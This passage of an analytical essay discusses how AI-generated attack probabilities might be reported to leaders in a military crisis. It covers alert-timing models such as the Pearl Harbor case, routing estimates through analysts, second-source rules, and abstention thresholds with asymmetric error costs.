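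Phua asks four questions about a response that bear on this formula. Whether others can see the response affects q. Whether it is reversible, creates commitments or narrows later options affects C, and these losses are easy to forget because they come later. Phua notes that extra surveillance may look like a search for targets, and that consulting allies may convince the opponent that a coalition is forming. The questions are biased towards quiet measures, but a visible alert may also deter an attack, which would raise L, and an adversary may find secret preparations more alarming than open ones if it discovers them. Phua accepts that delay is sometimes too dangerous.

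### Alerting now or waiting

A leader can also hold off in order to learn more. The model in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats this as a choice that an analyst repeats every 12 hours. The analyst first updates the probabilities of what the adversary intends and how far its preparations have gone, allowing for unreliable sources. The analyst then projects when an attack might come and compares alerting now with alerting at each later time. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, the expected loss from alerting at a given time is roughly

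cost of the alert + P(attack comes before forces are ready) × damage.

Waiting postpones the drawbacks of an alert and lets the analyst collect more signals, but the alert may then come too late. The analyst alerts if doing so now has the lowest expected loss, and otherwise waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation.

For Pearl Harbor, Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that a surprise attack on Oahu would do 100,000 times as much harm as an alert, and that the defenders needed two days to prepare. The model recommended an alert on 2 December 1941, five days before the attack, when the probability of an attack on Oahu was too small to show up on their graph. Even on 6 December, the model gave a much higher probability to an attack on Manila Bay. Its probability of an attack on Oahu within a week was only 2.5%, so anyone who waited for that attack to become likely would have given no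 warning.

The date depends heavily on the assumed damage, which the two researchers based on their sense of the history. The model also assumes that an attack will come eventually, so an alert can be too early but never a false alarm. Most importantly for a crisis between two nervous states, it assumes that an alert does not affect what the adversary does. That was reasonable for early December 1941, when the Japanese fleet was already at sea. But with these figures, a chance of just 1 in 100,000 that the alert would provoke an equally damaging attack would double the cost of the alert. The model could have recommended an American alert far too readily if it had been used in November 1983.

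### Rules between reporting and withholding

A government could let the advisor report evidence but not a probability. Someone else would then supply the probability, as the worried official does in Slovic and Lin's example.

Another rule would send estimates to analysts before leaders. This suits how the American military is adopting AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. Analysts could have caught the mistake about the Chinese ship's cargo if someone other than the author had checked the report. But they could also suppress a warning they disliked, as Israel's did in 1973. A time limit would help. After two hours, for example, the estimate would go to leaders automatically, with whatever the analysts had added. The choice of analysts also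 matters, because Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the agency that builds and owns an AI system to gain influence over decisions.

The arithmetic gives more support to a rule requiring a second source. If a leader goes on alert only when two independent systems warn of an attack, the leader will be on alert for about 90 attacks in 100,000 weeks instead of 95, but false alarms will fall from 1,998 to about 40. The net gain rises from 852 to more than 2,600. If the second system reports quickly, the leader loses almost nothing by waiting for it before ordering a visible alert. The rule should still apply to the response and not to the report, because an internal alert is already worthwhile at the 4.5% probability of attack that follows a single warning, and the second system may not report in time.

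Chow's rule, a standard engineering method from early work on character recognition, makes a classifier abstain when the probability of its most likely answer is below a set threshold. In its simple form, the rule would be dangerous here. The most likely answer is "no attack", at 95.5%, so an advisor that abstained only below 90% would report "no attack".

The mistake comes from treating all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed attack does 30 units of harm, a needless alert does 1, and abstaining and sending the case to an analyst does 0.5. The advisor should then answer "no attack" only if it estimates the probability of an attack at below about 1.7%, answer "attack" only if its estimate is above 50%, and refer everything in between to the analyst. The analyst should also see the estimate, because they couldn't tell a 2% case from a 49% case by the referral alone.

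Leaders could also set the cut-offs themselves. A head of government might ask to hear of any estimate above 1%, and to be woken for anything above 3% or for any tenfold rise. This would spare the leader a stream of tiny probabilities while leaving the value judgement with the person accountable for it. The leader would need to review the cut-offs as a crisis developed, because a figure that seemed right in calm times may seem wrong once an army is on the border.
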